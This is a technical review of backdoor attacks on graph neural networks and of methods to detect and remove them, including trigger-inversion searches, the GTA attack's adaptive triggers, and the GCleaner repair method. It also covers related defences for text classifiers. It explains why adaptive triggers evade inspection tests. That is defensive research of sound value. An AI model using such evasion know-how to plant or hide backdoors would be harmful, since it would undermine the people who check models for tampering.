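Suppose the easiest way to move all harmless molecules into the toxic class is to add two bonds, and the easiest way to move all toxic molecules into the harmless class is to replace three atoms. If the bond weight a and the atom weight b are both 1, these changes have sizes 2 and 3, so "toxic" is easier to reach and is the suspicious class. If a is 2 and b is 1, the sizes are 4 and 3, so the suspicious class becomes "harmless", even though the model is the same.

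The model does not determine the right weights. An inspector could base them on how hard each change is for an attacker to make or hide, but that difficulty varies by application. In a payment network, an attacker can add an edge by making a small payment, while an account's opening date may be impossible to change. The first inspection test on GNNs, by Xi and colleagues, simply adds the differences in topology and features.

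The outlier test cannot settle this with only two classes. The median lies halfway between the two sizes, so the anomaly index is 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67 for both, whether the sizes are 2 and 3 or 2 and 300.

Graph size also matters. One added edge is about 5% of the bonds in an average molecule from the toxicology set, but 0.004% of the edges in an average Android call graph. In a dataset with both small and large graphs, triggers can therefore rank differently depending on whether changes are measured as a percentage or as a number of edges.

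An inspector can avoid part of this problem by fixing the size of the trigger and comparing success rates directly, much as CLIP-Inspector does for images. For example, the search could look for the best three-atom trigger for each class and record how many molecules the classifier then assigns to that class. But the inspector still has to decide how many bonds and features the search may change, and the search may miss a backdoor with a larger trigger.

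### Molecules that cannot exist

A carbon atom normally forms four bonds. If it is already attached to four other atoms, adding an edge produces a graph of an impossible molecule. A search that may add any edge could find that such a carbon makes the classifier output "toxic". This can happen even in a clean model, because its training data contained no graphs like that. The inspector would then report a backdoor because of a trigger that nobody could build into a real compound.

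Rules of chemistry also make the search smaller. In *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the poisoned molecules from four graph attacks through checks like those in chemistry software. A molecule passed if its atoms and bonds were chemically valid and its graph matched its written formula. On Tox21, the collection behind the toxicology set, 24% to 26% passed on average, depending on the attack. On three other datasets, 5% to 17% passed. These rates are low even though they tried to attach each trigger at atoms that could take another bond.

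If a quarter of the inspector's 7,752 options passed, about 1,900 would be left, or fewer than 400 if only 5% passed. These counts are only a rough guide, because the attackers did not choose their triggers at random from all possible rewirings.

Whether to restrict the search to valid molecules depends on how users will run the model. If the system accepts graphs directly and never checks them, an attacker can use an impossible molecule as a trigger, and an inspector who searched only valid ones would miss it. A perfect check is also not possible, because, as Xi and colleagues point out, it is fundamentally difficult to verify whether a compound exists for a given molecular graph.

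Other kinds of graph have their own rules. An attacker who modifies an Android app has to keep it working, so Xi and colleagues let their attack add calls that have no effect, but not remove existing ones. They also limited which functions the new calls could join. The attack that changed only topology still succeeded 94.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% without these limits. The rules help an inspector more than they hinder this attacker, because they leave fewer patterns to search. If one of three functions already calls another, for example, keeping that call rules out half of the 8 possible wirings.

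### Where the running time goes

The cost of a gradient search is roughly

classes × graphs × placements × optimisation steps × time for one pass through the model

The toxicity classifier has two classes, and the search for each class uses the 100 molecules from the other. For illustration, assume a search takes 1,000 steps and a graphics card processes 10,000 small molecules per second. The inspector could instead try every option, which requires no gradients or optimisation steps.

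| Search | Model passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search at one chosen place per molecule | 200,000 | 20 seconds |
| Gradient search at every group of three atoms | 194 million | 5.4 hours |
| Every wiring of every three atoms | 1.55 million | 2.6 minutes |
| The same, with ten possible elements per atom | 1.55 billion | 43 hours |
| Every wiring of every six atoms | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 206 days |

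For three-atom triggers that change only bonds, trying every possibility is faster than running a gradient search in every place, and it avoids the rounding problem. The inspector can then count how many molecules each shape moves into the other class. Exhaustive search becomes impractical when the trigger also changes several features or has six atoms, which makes a gradient search more attractive.

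The placement rule has the largest effect on how long a gradient search takes. Choosing one place per molecule instead of trying all 969 makes the search 969 times faster. But the inspector will miss the backdoor if it responds only when the trigger is somewhere else.

Searching larger graphs takes more computation. A GNN passes information along every edge in each layer, and an average call graph has about 1,300 times as many edges as a molecule. It also has about 32 million times as many places for a three-node trigger, so an inspector of the malware detector could try only a small sample of them.

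In node classification, the inspector can save time by computing only the part of the network within K edges of the trigger, where K is the number of layers. How much this saves depends on how fast the neighbourhood grows. If every node has d neighbours and none of them overlap, the number of nodes within K edges is

1 + d + d(d − 1) + d(d − 1)² + … + d(d − 1)ᴷ⁻¹

The network of Facebook pages that Xi and colleagues used has 12,539 nodes with about 17 neighbours each. The formula gives 290 nodes for two layers, 4,642 for three, and more than the whole network for four. These figures are approximate because real neighbourhoods overlap and some pages have far more links than average. But with more than a few layers, the neighbourhood may include almost every node, leaving little to exclude. Molecules don't have this problem because their atoms have about two neighbours on average, and a neighbourhood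 can't contain more than the molecule's 19 or so atoms.

Xi and colleagues gave "the prohibitive complexity of GNNs" as one reason why inspecting them for shortcuts is hard, but did not support the claim with a running time. They did measure how a network's complexity affects the attack. As they went from one layer to three, the attack success rate rose from 95.4% to 99.1% and the system's overall accuracy from 92.2% to 95.2%. This suggests that simpler networks would be less useful and not much safer, but it doesn't show how long an inspection takes. Zhang and colleagues call the overhead of GCleaner acceptable and give its length in training rounds, 20 of which go to recovering the trigger.

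The models in these experiments were small. Most of the networks in Xi and colleagues' study had two layers, and the encoder pre-trained on 456,000 molecules had five. If each layer turns 300 numbers into 300 others, it has about 90,000 weights, so five layers have about 450,000. The basic version of BERT, a language model that inspectors of text classifiers often work with, has about 110 million. Inspectors have searched models of this type in minutes, so the number of parameters probably isn't what makes a GNN hard to inspect. The graphs are the more likely cause, because a trigger can be in so many places and edges cannot change gradually. The search is still feasible for small triggers in small molecules.

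### How inspectors search text models

Text is also discrete. A language model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed dictionary. BERT's dictionary has 30,522 tokens, and no valid token lies halfway between two others. Trigger inversion still works fairly well on text classifiers.

PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. It also rewrites the early steps of the model as matrix multiplications so that gradients can reach these probabilities. It then takes the most likely words and tests whether the model is unusually good at telling apart sentences with and without them, rather than trying to recover the complete trigger, which may be a long phrase.

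Liu and colleagues evaluated PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, using up to 20 clean sentences per class. Its ROC-AUC was around 0.9. GBDA, a Gumbel-softmax method they adapted for comparison, reached 0.70, so sampling alone did not solve the problem of discrete inputs. They still had to turn GBDA's top candidates into real tokens and test them.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, deal with rounding more directly. Their search treats each trigger token as a weighted average of all the tokens in the dictionary. A softmax with a temperature sets the weights, and the search proceeds as follows:

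1. It starts at a high temperature, where many tokens can share the weight and the loss changes smoothly.
2. When the loss falls below a set bound, it halves the temperature, which concentrates the weight on fewer tokens.
3. If the loss is above the bound at the next check, it raises the temperature again, adds random noise to the weights and continues from there.
4. It accepts a trigger only if each position holds a single token and the loss is still below the bound.

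This works because the real trigger has a low loss at every temperature. If the search ends at a single token with a high loss, that token must be wrong, and the search can go back. Most optimisation problems have no such simple test for a false minimum.

The same procedure would help with the four edges in the rounding example. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns four weights of 0.4 into weights of 0.31, and their sum drops from 1.6 to 1.23. The node stops firing, the loss rises and the search tries other weights. Two weights of 0.8 become 0.94 each, so their sum rises from 1.6 to 1.88 and the node keeps firing.

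On TrojAI's text models, Shen and colleagues report detection accuracy of 90.5–97.5% across three tasks, taking 200 to 599 seconds per model. Leaving out the temperature changes caused more false alarms, and leaving out the backtracking caused more missed backdoors. An attacker could reduce the method's accuracy to 55–65% by training the model to keep a moderately high loss on inputs with the trigger, but this also cut the attack's success rate to about 43–53%.

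These results depend on a good threshold below which a loss counts as suspicious. Shen and colleagues set it for the TrojAI models using a quarter of the training models, and they knew which of those had backdoors. In separate tests on three stealthier attacks, the method was 95%, 100% and 87.5% accurate, but the threshold was 0.3 for the first two attacks and 1 for the last. Someone inspecting a single downloaded model would not know which threshold to use. Someone inspecting a graph encoder would have the same problem, even with an equally good search.

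Word order also makes text easier to search than graphs. A sentence of 19 tokens has only 20 places to insert a phrase, including the two ends, while a molecule of 19 atoms has 969 groups of three atoms. Every sentence has positions such as "after the first word", so an inspector can insert the same phrase in the same place each time, much like stamping the corner of a picture. Some TrojAI triggers work only in the second half of a sentence, but an inspector can easily cover these by trying a few positions.

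Searching for a pattern in a molecule also means choosing bonds, whereas a phrase only needs its tokens in order, because the language model computes how they relate to the rest of the sentence. Three new atoms have three possible bonds among themselves and 57 to the atoms of a 19-atom molecule. Each of these 60 bonds can be present or absent, which gives about 10¹⁸ combinations, although most are chemically impossible.

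Each position in a trigger phrase holds exactly one token, so lowering the temperature shifts weight between the tokens until one has all of it. A graph trigger can have any number of edges. Lowering the temperature pushes each edge separately towards present or absent, but the search still has to find out how many edges to include.

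## The first inspection test on graph networks

In 2020, Xi and colleagues used a version of Neural Cleanse to search a real graph classifier for shortcuts. They wanted to know whether it would detect their new attack, GTA (Graph Trojaning Attack). The search revealed backdoors with universal triggers in a molecule classifier, even though bonds are discrete, but it could not tell a model with GTA's adaptive triggers from a clean one.

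Xi and colleagues published the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021. Their first preprint, from June 2020, presents GTA as the first backdoor attack on GNNs, but Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) had posted *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* two days earlier.

### Triggers fitted to each graph

GTA gives the attacker a backdoored encoder and a trigger generator. The generator takes a small piece of a graph, along with its surroundings, and returns a replacement for that piece with the same number of nodes but new edges and features. Two molecules will usually get different triggers, but the encoder places both altered molecules near the target class.

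Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two simpler attacks that use a universal trigger, which is the same pattern for every graph. In BL-I, every node of the trigger is connected to every other, so a three-node trigger is always a triangle, and the attacker optimises only the features. In BL-II, the attacker also optimises the edges.

The table shows the attack success rates Xi and colleagues measured. The figures in brackets are the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. ChEMBL is the collection of 456,000 molecules that the publicly released encoder was trained on, and the AIDS set contains 2,000 compounds, each labelled active or inactive.

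| Task | BL-I | BL-II | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, encoder pre-trained on ChEMBL | 83.5% (0.6) | 86.0% (0.0) | 96.4% (0.1) |
| AIDS, encoder pre-trained on the toxicity set | 89.4% (1.7) | 95.5% (1.3) | 98.0% (1.4) |
| Bitcoin network | 52.1% (0.9) | 68.6% (1.2) | 89.7% (0.9) |

Fitting the trigger to its surroundings helps most in the Bitcoin network, where GTA's success rate was 21 points above BL-II's. It also makes the trigger less noticeable. On the toxicity task, a GTA trigger changed the average number of edges per node by 0.007, half as much as a BL-I trigger.

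GTA was designed partly to avoid detection. Xi and colleagues argue that a universal trigger makes the altered graphs easy to spot because they all share the same pattern. But they did not train GTA to pass the inspection test described here, so an attacker who did might make the backdoor even harder to detect.

### What it costs to reach a class

Neural Cleanse measures a trigger by the size of its mask. Xi and colleagues instead measure how much a graph changes when the trigger g replaces a piece r of it with the same number of nodes:

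Δ(g, r) = |X(g₁) − X(r₁)| + |X(g₂) − X(r₂)| + … + |X(gₙ) − X(rₙ)|

The vectors X(g₁) and X(r₁) describe the trigger's first node and the node it replaces, and the bars stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The cost should cover changes to both topology and features. If each atom's vector has one entry for every possible bond and one for every element, a trigger that adds a bond and turns a carbon into a nitrogen has a cost of 4, two for each change.

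For each class y, the inspector looks for the trigger that moves all the graphs from other classes into y at the lowest total cost. Xi and colleagues call the result the minimum perturbation cost:

MPC(y) = min over g of Σ over G not in y of min over r in G of Δ(g, r)

subject to h( f( G with g in place of r ) ) = y

The inner minimum determines where the trigger goes. In each graph, the inspector replaces the piece that requires the least change. The condition on the last line is stricter than the one in Neural Cleanse, which accepts a trigger that works on 99% of images.

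Because the attacks use different kinds of triggers, Xi and colleagues ran three versions of the search:

- The universal search uses the same edges and features for every graph.
- The mixed search uses the same edges for every graph but fits the features to each one.
- The adapted search fits both edges and features to each graph.

More freedom can only lower the cost. Suppose the inspector has two candidate triggers and three molecules:

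| | Cost of trigger A | Cost of trigger B | Cheaper of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Molecule 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Molecule 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 12 |

A universal search has to choose A for all three molecules, at a cost of 14. An adapted search can use B for molecule 2, which lowers the cost to 12. This drop happens in both clean and backdoored models, and in the experiment the costs fell in every model as the search became more adaptive.

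### Why the original outlier test fails with two classes

The outlier test that Wang and colleagues use can't flag anything in the toxicity classifier, because with two classes both always get the same anomaly index. To see why, let the two trigger sizes be a and b, with a smaller than b. Then

median = (a + b) / 2

distance of each size from the median = (b − a) / 2

MAD = median of those two equal distances = (b − a) / 2

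anomaly index = ( (b − a) / 2 ) / ( 1.4826 × (b − a) / 2 ) = 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

The sizes cancel, so the index stays well below the threshold of 2 no matter how small the planted trigger is. If a and b are equal, the index is 0/0, which is undefined.

A third class makes the test possible, but the result depends heavily on the middle size. With sizes of 20, 90 and 100, the median is 90, the MAD is 10 and the smallest size has an index of 70 / 14.8 ≈ 4.7. If the middle size drops to 70, the MAD rises to 30 and the index of the smallest falls to 1.1, so the test misses the trigger even though its size is still 20.

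Xi and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing distributions, which give the inspector many measurements per class instead of one. They took 100 molecules from each class of the toxicity set and recorded how much each had to be changed for the model to assign it to the other class. They then compared the changes needed to enter one class with those needed to enter the other.

### Reading the p-values

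The experiment covered four toxicity classifiers, all built on the encoder pre-trained on ChEMBL. One was clean, and the others had backdoors from BL-I, BL-II and GTA. All three attacks targeted class 1.

To compare the two sets of costs, Xi and colleagues used a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Take any budget c and work out what share of graphs the search can move into class 1 for c or less, and what share it can move into class 0. If class 1 is cheaper to reach, its share will be at least as large at every budget. The test finds the budget at which class 1 is furthest behind. If 70% of graphs can enter class 0 for that amount but only 26% can enter class 1, the gap D is 0.44. With 100 costs on each side, the p-value is roughly

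p ≈ exp( −100 × D² )

A gap of 0 gives p = 1, and a gap of 0.44 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

The null hypothesis in this test is that the target class is easier to reach, which is what a backdoor should cause. A small p-value is evidence against this, so a **large** p-value is the sign of a backdoor. This reverses the usual convention, in which the null hypothesis is that nothing is wrong and a small p-value is a reason for alarm. The table gives the reported p-values, with the approximate gap each implies in brackets.

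| Search | Clean model | BL-I | BL-II | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ (0.44) | 1.0 (0) | 0.18 (0.13) | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ (0.38) |
| Mixed | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ (0.49) | 1.0 (0) | 0.26 (0.12) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ (0.54) |
| Adapted | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ (0.33) | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.084 (0.16) | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ (0.26) |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, all three searches flag BL-I and BL-II and pass both the clean model and GTA. In the mixed search, the GTA model even looks less suspicious than the clean one.

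These verdicts are weaker than they appear, because a large p-value means only that the data are consistent with the null hypothesis. If a clean model has two classes that are equally easy to reach, its p-value falls below 0.05 only 5% of the time by construction, so the test would flag it as backdoored in 95% of cases. A small sample can also cause a false alarm. With only 10 molecules per class, the clean model's gap of 0.44 would give a p-value of about 0.14, and the test would flag it as backdoored.

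The clean model passed because class 1 was much harder to reach than class 0. Xi and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups of molecules. Class size may also contribute. Their target, class 1, contains only 1,333 of the 10,315 molecules. A classifier trained on such uneven data tends to favour the larger class, so moving a molecule into the smaller one takes a bigger change.

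Xi and colleagues knew that the target was class 1 and tested only that class. An inspector who does not know the target would have to test both. In the clean model, class 0 is easy to reach, so testing it as the target would probably give a large p-value and a false alarm.

The universal search still detected an effect of the backdoors. The gap shrank from 0.44 in the clean model to 0 with BL-I and 0.13 with BL-II, which means the planted triggers had made class 1 much easier to reach relative to class 0. An inspector would need a trustworthy clean model for comparison to see this change, and could not interpret the gap of a single downloaded model.

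### Why GTA escaped the search

Xi and colleagues gave three reasons why it is hard to inspect GNNs for shortcuts: graphs are discrete, GNNs are prohibitively complex, and with an adaptive trigger the shortcut may differ from one graph to the next. Their experiment helps to separate these reasons because all four models used the same kind of network on the same kind of molecules and were searched in the same way. If discrete bonds or the network's complexity had made the search fail, it should also have missed BL-I and BL-II. Most of the difficulty on this task therefore comes from the adaptive triggers.

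The universal search failed on GTA because it looked for one pattern that works on every molecule, and the attacker planted no such pattern. This doesn't explain why the adapted search also failed, since it allowed a different pattern for each molecule.

The likely reason is that, in clean models too, a small change tailored to a single input can cause an error, and only a change shared by all inputs has to be large. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) relies on this contrast for image models, as Neural Cleanse does. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) checked whether it holds for as few as two images, using 50 pairs for each of six clean classifiers. For most pairs, the smallest change that worked on both images was larger than the change either image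 needed alone.

To illustrate the effect on the search with invented numbers, suppose that in a clean model it takes a change of size 30 to move all graphs at once but only 5 to move a single graph, and that every planted trigger has size 6.

| Model | Cost per graph, one change for all | Cost per graph, separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 | 5 |
| Universal trigger | 6 | 5 |
| Adaptive triggers | 30 | 5 |

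The universal trigger stands out in the middle column because no other pattern that small works on every graph. Adaptive triggers do not reduce the pattern size in that column, since no single one works on every graph. In the last column, the search finds ordinary weaknesses that need smaller patterns than any planted trigger, so all three models look the same.

The measured results are less extreme, but they follow this pattern. When Xi and colleagues moved from the universal to the adapted search, the clean model's gap fell from 0.44 to 0.33, while the gaps for BL-I and BL-II rose slightly or stayed about the same, so the clean and backdoored models became harder to tell apart. Giving the search more freedom did not help it find adaptive triggers, and it made universal triggers less obvious.

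### The same test on other data

An appendix to the June 2020 preprint reports the same test on the AIDS and Bitcoin tasks. As before, the target was the smallest class, and large p-values point to a backdoor.

| Task and search | Clean model | BL-I | BL-II | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS, universal | 0.027 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.039 |
| AIDS, mixed | 0.0031 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.018 |
| AIDS, adapted | 0.0031 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.0078 |
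| Bitcoin, universal | 0.0091 | 0.76 | 0.038 | 0.000096 |
| Bitcoin, mixed | 0.00028 | 0.55 | 0.0079 | 0.0023 |
| Bitcoin, adapted | 0.00028 | 0.44 | 0.00059 | 0.0043 |

The AIDS results agree with those for toxicity, though the clean model passed the universal search only narrowly. On the Bitcoin network, the search detected BL-I but missed BL-II, which also uses a universal trigger. Adaptive triggers therefore can't fully explain why the search misses backdoors on large graphs.

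Xi and colleagues had to adapt the search to the Bitcoin dataset because it is a single network rather than a set of graphs. They tried each candidate trigger in 10 randomly chosen places and kept it if it changed at least 80% of the predictions for unlabelled nodes within reach. From the triggers that passed, they selected the one that required the smallest change to the network. Because they tested so few places, the search may have found triggers that would not work across the whole network. The search missed BL-II but detected BL-I, which had a lower success rate (52.1% compared with 68.6%), so a weak backdoor does not explain why it missed BL-II.

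The appendix also compares each backdoored model directly with the clean one. For each class, Xi and colleagues used a t-test whose null hypothesis was that the average costs in the two models are the same. In this test, a small p-value indicates a backdoor. On the toxicity and AIDS tasks, every p-value for BL-I and BL-II was below 0.00002, so both attacks had clearly changed the costs.

Xi and colleagues conclude that the costs for GTA are indistinguishable from those of the clean model, but their numbers are more ambiguous. They made 12 comparisons across the two tasks, three searches and two classes, and 6 gave a p-value between 0.011 and 0.046. If GTA had no effect on the costs, fewer than one of the 12 p-values should fall below 0.05 on average. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same models and molecules, and none would remain significant after a strict correction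 for multiple tests. Still, GTA may have a small effect on the costs that a larger sample could confirm.

However, Xi and colleagues did not compare clean models trained separately, which might also differ in how easily each class can be reached. Without that baseline, an inspector cannot tell how much of a difference is due to the backdoor.

### Inspecting a two-class model without a reference

The toxicity, AIDS and Bitcoin tests cover 12 models, of which only 3 are clean. None of the 3 produced a false alarm, but a test that wrongly flags 63% of clean models would still clear all 3 about 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, even when the target class is given. The test also requires a finished classifier, because an encoder alone has no classes whose costs an inspector could compare.

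For image models, Xiang and colleagues found a way to judge each of two classes separately, without knowing the target or having a clean model for comparison. To check whether class 1 is a target, the inspector takes clean images from class 0 and proceeds as follows:

1. For one image, find a very small change that moves it into class 1.
2. Apply the same change to the other class 0 images and note which of them also move.
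3. Repeat from new random starting points until no further images move, and record the share that moved at least once.
4. Do this for every image and average the shares.

Xiang and colleagues call this average the expected transferability (ET) and suspect a backdoor if it is above one half. The threshold comes from looking at pairs of images. Let M be the probability that the changes work in both directions, so that the first image's change moves the second and vice versa. Let N be the probability that neither works. In the remaining cases, one change works and the other does not, and each direction is equally likely. This gives

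ET = M + (1 − M − N) / 2 = 1/2 + (M − N) / 2

ET is above one half exactly when M is larger than N. In a backdoored model, the search often finds the trigger or something close to it, which works on nearly every image. For example, if M is 0.9 and N is 0.05, ET is 0.925. In a clean model, most small changes work only on the image they were made for. If M is 0.05 and N is 0.75, ET is 0.15.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on hundreds of two-class image models, using 20 clean images per class. For triggers that add a pattern to the existing pixel values, they identified every target class in 136 of 145 backdoored models and wrongly flagged none of 145 clean ones. For patches that replace the pixels underneath, they succeeded on 103 of 105 backdoored models but wrongly flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones. Mask size, the measure Neural Cleanse uses, could also separate target classes from others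 within one dataset, but the right threshold changed with image size.

In principle the method also applies to other kinds of data, as Xiang and colleagues say, but they tested it only on images. Using it on molecules would first require a rule for applying "the same change" to a different molecule. The threshold of one half would also need checking, because part of the argument for it assumes that inputs vary continuously, so that two clean inputs almost never share the same smallest change. Molecules have far fewer possible small changes. If adding one particular bond is the easiest way to change how the model classifies many of them, ET could be high in a clean model.

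GTA would probably escape this test as well, because ET rises when a change found for one input works on others, and GTA fits each trigger to its own graph. An experiment could fairly easily show whether GTA's triggers work on other molecules, by inserting each molecule's trigger into the rest and counting how many change class.

### How later work reads the result

No one seems to have published a replication of the inspection test with more clean models or an unknown target class. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* mentions model inspection only briefly and considers it of limited use for GNNs because it tries to reconstruct one unified trigger. This fairly explains why the search missed GTA, but it leaves out that the search detected both universal triggers on the two molecular tasks.

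Attackers have since moved further towards adaptive triggers. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* describes early universal triggers for node classification as less effective and lists several adaptive attacks that followed, starting with GTA. Among them, UGBA selects which nodes to attack so that it stays within a small budget, and DPGBA trains its triggers to resemble the normal data around them. A search for one small pattern that works everywhere is poorly suited to detecting either attack.

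## GCleaner and the recovery of triggers from embeddings

Three years after Xi and colleagues published their inspection test, reverse engineering of graph triggers was still an idea for future research. In their 2024 survey, Yang and colleagues listed only three defences for graph networks, all of which look for suspicious graphs. To judge a model, they suggested adapting a method from image defences. The inspector would reconstruct a possible trigger, then use extreme value analysis, a statistical check for outliers, to verify it and identify the target class. They had in mind a black-box inspector, who can send graphs to the model and read its answers but has no access to gradients, so the search would have to proceed by trial and error.

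GCleaner, from the same year, fills part of this gap. It recovers a trigger from a finished model and a few clean graphs, but it needs the model's weights and gradients. Zhang and colleagues built it to repair models, because a pre-trained model may be too expensive to throw away. GCleaner therefore assumes that the model has a backdoor and does not test for one.

### What different triggers have in common

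GCleaner searches for an effect on the embeddings, whereas Xi and colleagues searched for a pattern in the input. In a backdoored model, graphs that contain the trigger gather in a dense region of embedding space close to the target class, even if they otherwise have little in common.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They averaged it over pairs of inputs, with and without a trigger.

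| Model | Similarity with trigger | Similarity without trigger | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.043 |
| GTA | 0.793 | 0.471 | 0.322 |
| Sub-BA | 0.874 | 0.498 | 0.376 |
| Motif-BA | 0.875 | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| Exp-BA | 0.914 | 0.425 | 0.489 |

Sub-BA inserts a randomly generated subgraph at random nodes. Exp-BA puts its trigger on the nodes an explainer identifies as most important, and Motif-BA chooses a small pattern according to how often it occurs in the data. GTA, which uses adaptive triggers, has the lowest similarity of the four, but still nearly twice that of the clean model.

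Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that the model learns the trigger sooner than the features of clean graphs, because the trigger keeps appearing with the same label. Later in the paper, however, they argue that graph triggers are less likely to be learned fast. They use this to explain why ABL, an image defence that looks for examples a model learns unusually quickly, left attack success rates of 11% to 55% in their tests. The measured similarities don't depend on either explanation, but the reason for them is less clear than the paper suggests.

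### How the search works

The search repeats four steps over batches of clean graphs:

1. GNNExplainer scores how much the model's prediction for each graph depends on each node, and the method selects the n least important nodes.
2. A small neural network, the generator, reads the features of these nodes and outputs new features and new edges for them, using a straight-through estimator to round the edges.
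3. The generated subgraph replaces the n selected nodes.
4. The model computes embeddings for the altered graphs, and gradient descent adjusts the generator to make these embeddings more alike.

Placing the trigger on unimportant nodes makes the test stricter, because the nodes the model relied on are still in the graph. If the prediction still changes, the model must be giving more weight to the new nodes than to those. The search also doesn't have to try every position, although GNNExplainer has to run a small optimisation for each graph.

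The last step rewards triggers that make the embeddings of different graphs more similar. Suppose two graphs have the embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. If a trigger adds (10, 0) to both, they become (13, 1) and (11, 3), and the similarity rises to 0.98. The trigger now makes up most of each vector, so the differences between the graphs have little effect on the similarity.

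Unlike Neural Cleanse, GCleaner needs only one search, because its loss isn't specific to any class. An inspector could find the likely target class afterwards by checking which class the classifier assigns to the altered graphs. The method still needs a working classifier, since the explainer needs a prediction to explain.

The inspector also has to choose n without knowing the size of the real trigger. Zhang and colleagues' test on the AIDS compounds suggests that this choice matters, although they argue that the exact number is unimportant because message passing gathers the trigger's information at one critical node. With a one-node trigger, the repaired model still had an ASR of 23%. Larger values of n removed more of the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy, from 97.8% with one node to 80.6% at the largest setting.

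### The sign of the loss

The formulas in the second version of the paper do not match this description. They define the loss for a pair of altered graphs p and q, and then the total that the generator should minimise, as

L(p, q) = − cos( embedding of p, embedding of q )

total = sum over all pairs of max( 0, T − L(p, q) )

where T is a threshold meant to ensure high similarity. Substituting the first line into the second gives max(0, T + cos), which grows as the embeddings become more alike. With T = 0.9, the pair in the example contributes 1.5 before the trigger and 1.88 after it. Minimising this total would push the embeddings apart.

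Changing the second formula to max(0, T + L(p, q)) fixes this. The pair then contributes 0.3 before the trigger and nothing after it, so the search stops increasing the similarity once it exceeds T. The mistake is probably in the second formula, because a later equation about an attacker who tries to evade GCleaner uses the first formula correctly. The experiments probably used the intended sign, because a search that drove embeddings apart would be unlikely to find triggers that send nearly every graph to one class, as the recovered triggers did.

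Anyone who reimplements GCleaner from the printed equations should check this first.

### Unlearning the trigger

To remove the backdoor, GCleaner makes two copies of the model. It fine-tunes one on clean graphs and then freezes it as the "teacher". It trains the other, the "student", to meet three goals:

- The student should give the same output for a graph with and without the recovered trigger.
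- On clean graphs, it should agree with the teacher.
- In every layer, it should attend to the same nodes with and without the trigger, as measured by Grad-CAM, an explainer that works from gradients.

Zhang and colleagues tested what each goal contributes, using Sub-BA on the AIDS compounds. The ASR started at 95.8% and clean accuracy at 97.1%. The first goal alone cut the ASR to 9.7% but reduced accuracy to 79.1%. Adding the teacher raised accuracy to 92.4%, with an ASR of 13.0%. With all three goals, accuracy was 95.4% and the ASR was 6.6%.

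The main experiments used four datasets of small graphs and all four attacks. Each attack poisoned 5% of the training data with a trigger about a fifth the size of an average graph. The ranges below cover the four attacks.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 79–91% | 0–3.4% | 68.3–69.6% | 67.4–68.1% |
| COLLAB (research collaborations) | 77–83% | 2.0–4.9% | 78.7–79.7% | 77.1–79.1% |
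| AIDS | 96–99% | 2.0–6.8% | 95.1–97.9% | 94.6–96.1% |
| Fingerprint | 94–100% | 3.1–6.9% | 60.3–61.5% | 58.7–61.0% |

The ASR fell below 7% in every case, and accuracy never dropped by more than 2.7 percentage points.

The Bitcoin results are the least informative. Unlike the single network that Xi and colleagues attacked, this dataset is a collection of 1,174 small transaction graphs, 845 of which belong to class 0. A model that always predicted class 0 would be right about 72% of the time, more often than any model in the table. Since the attack targeted class 1, such a model would also have an ASR of zero. The low ASR on Bitcoin could therefore be partly because the repaired models rarely predict class 1. The other three datasets don't have this problem, since their models are far more accurate than a constant prediction.

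According to the abstract, GCleaner reduces the ASR to 10% with only 1% of clean data. The 1% figure comes from a separate test of how much data the method needs, while the results in the table use 3%. For the AIDS dataset, 1% is about 20 compounds and 3% is about 60.

GCleaner also worked without any data from the original task. When Zhang and colleagues repaired the AIDS models with graphs from either COLLAB or NCI1, another public dataset, the ASR fell to between 9% and 13%, and accuracy was 88% to 93%. The result with COLLAB is surprising because its graphs represent scientific collaborations, while the AIDS models classify chemical compounds. Apparently, the search only needs to find a change that reliably pushes embeddings in the harmful direction, even if that change doesn't look like a plausible trigger in a molecule.

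### Natural weaknesses and planted triggers

An inspector needs to know whether the search has found a planted trigger or a natural shortcut of the kind clean models also have. The best evidence on this comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the explainer with random placement. The whole comparison appears to use the AIDS dataset, because the GNNExplainer figures match the main results for that dataset.

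| Attack | Placement | Success of recovered trigger | Similarity to real trigger | ASR after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-BA | Random | 95.8% | 0.685 | 15.3% |
| Sub-BA | GNNExplainer | 98.4% | 0.625 | 6.6% |
| GTA | Random | 100% | 0.814 | 17.5% |
| GTA | GNNExplainer | 100% | 0.624 | 2.0% |
| Exp-BA | Random | 88.6% | 0.761 | 19.1% |
| Exp-BA | GNNExplainer | 97.7% | 0.687 | 6.8% |
| Motif-BA | Random | 82.2% | 0.564 | 30.8% |
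| Motif-BA | GNNExplainer | 79.7% | 0.636 | 4.1% |

The third column shows how often the recovered trigger sent graphs to the attacker's target class. The fourth compares the model's internal features for graphs with the recovered trigger to those for graphs with the real trigger.

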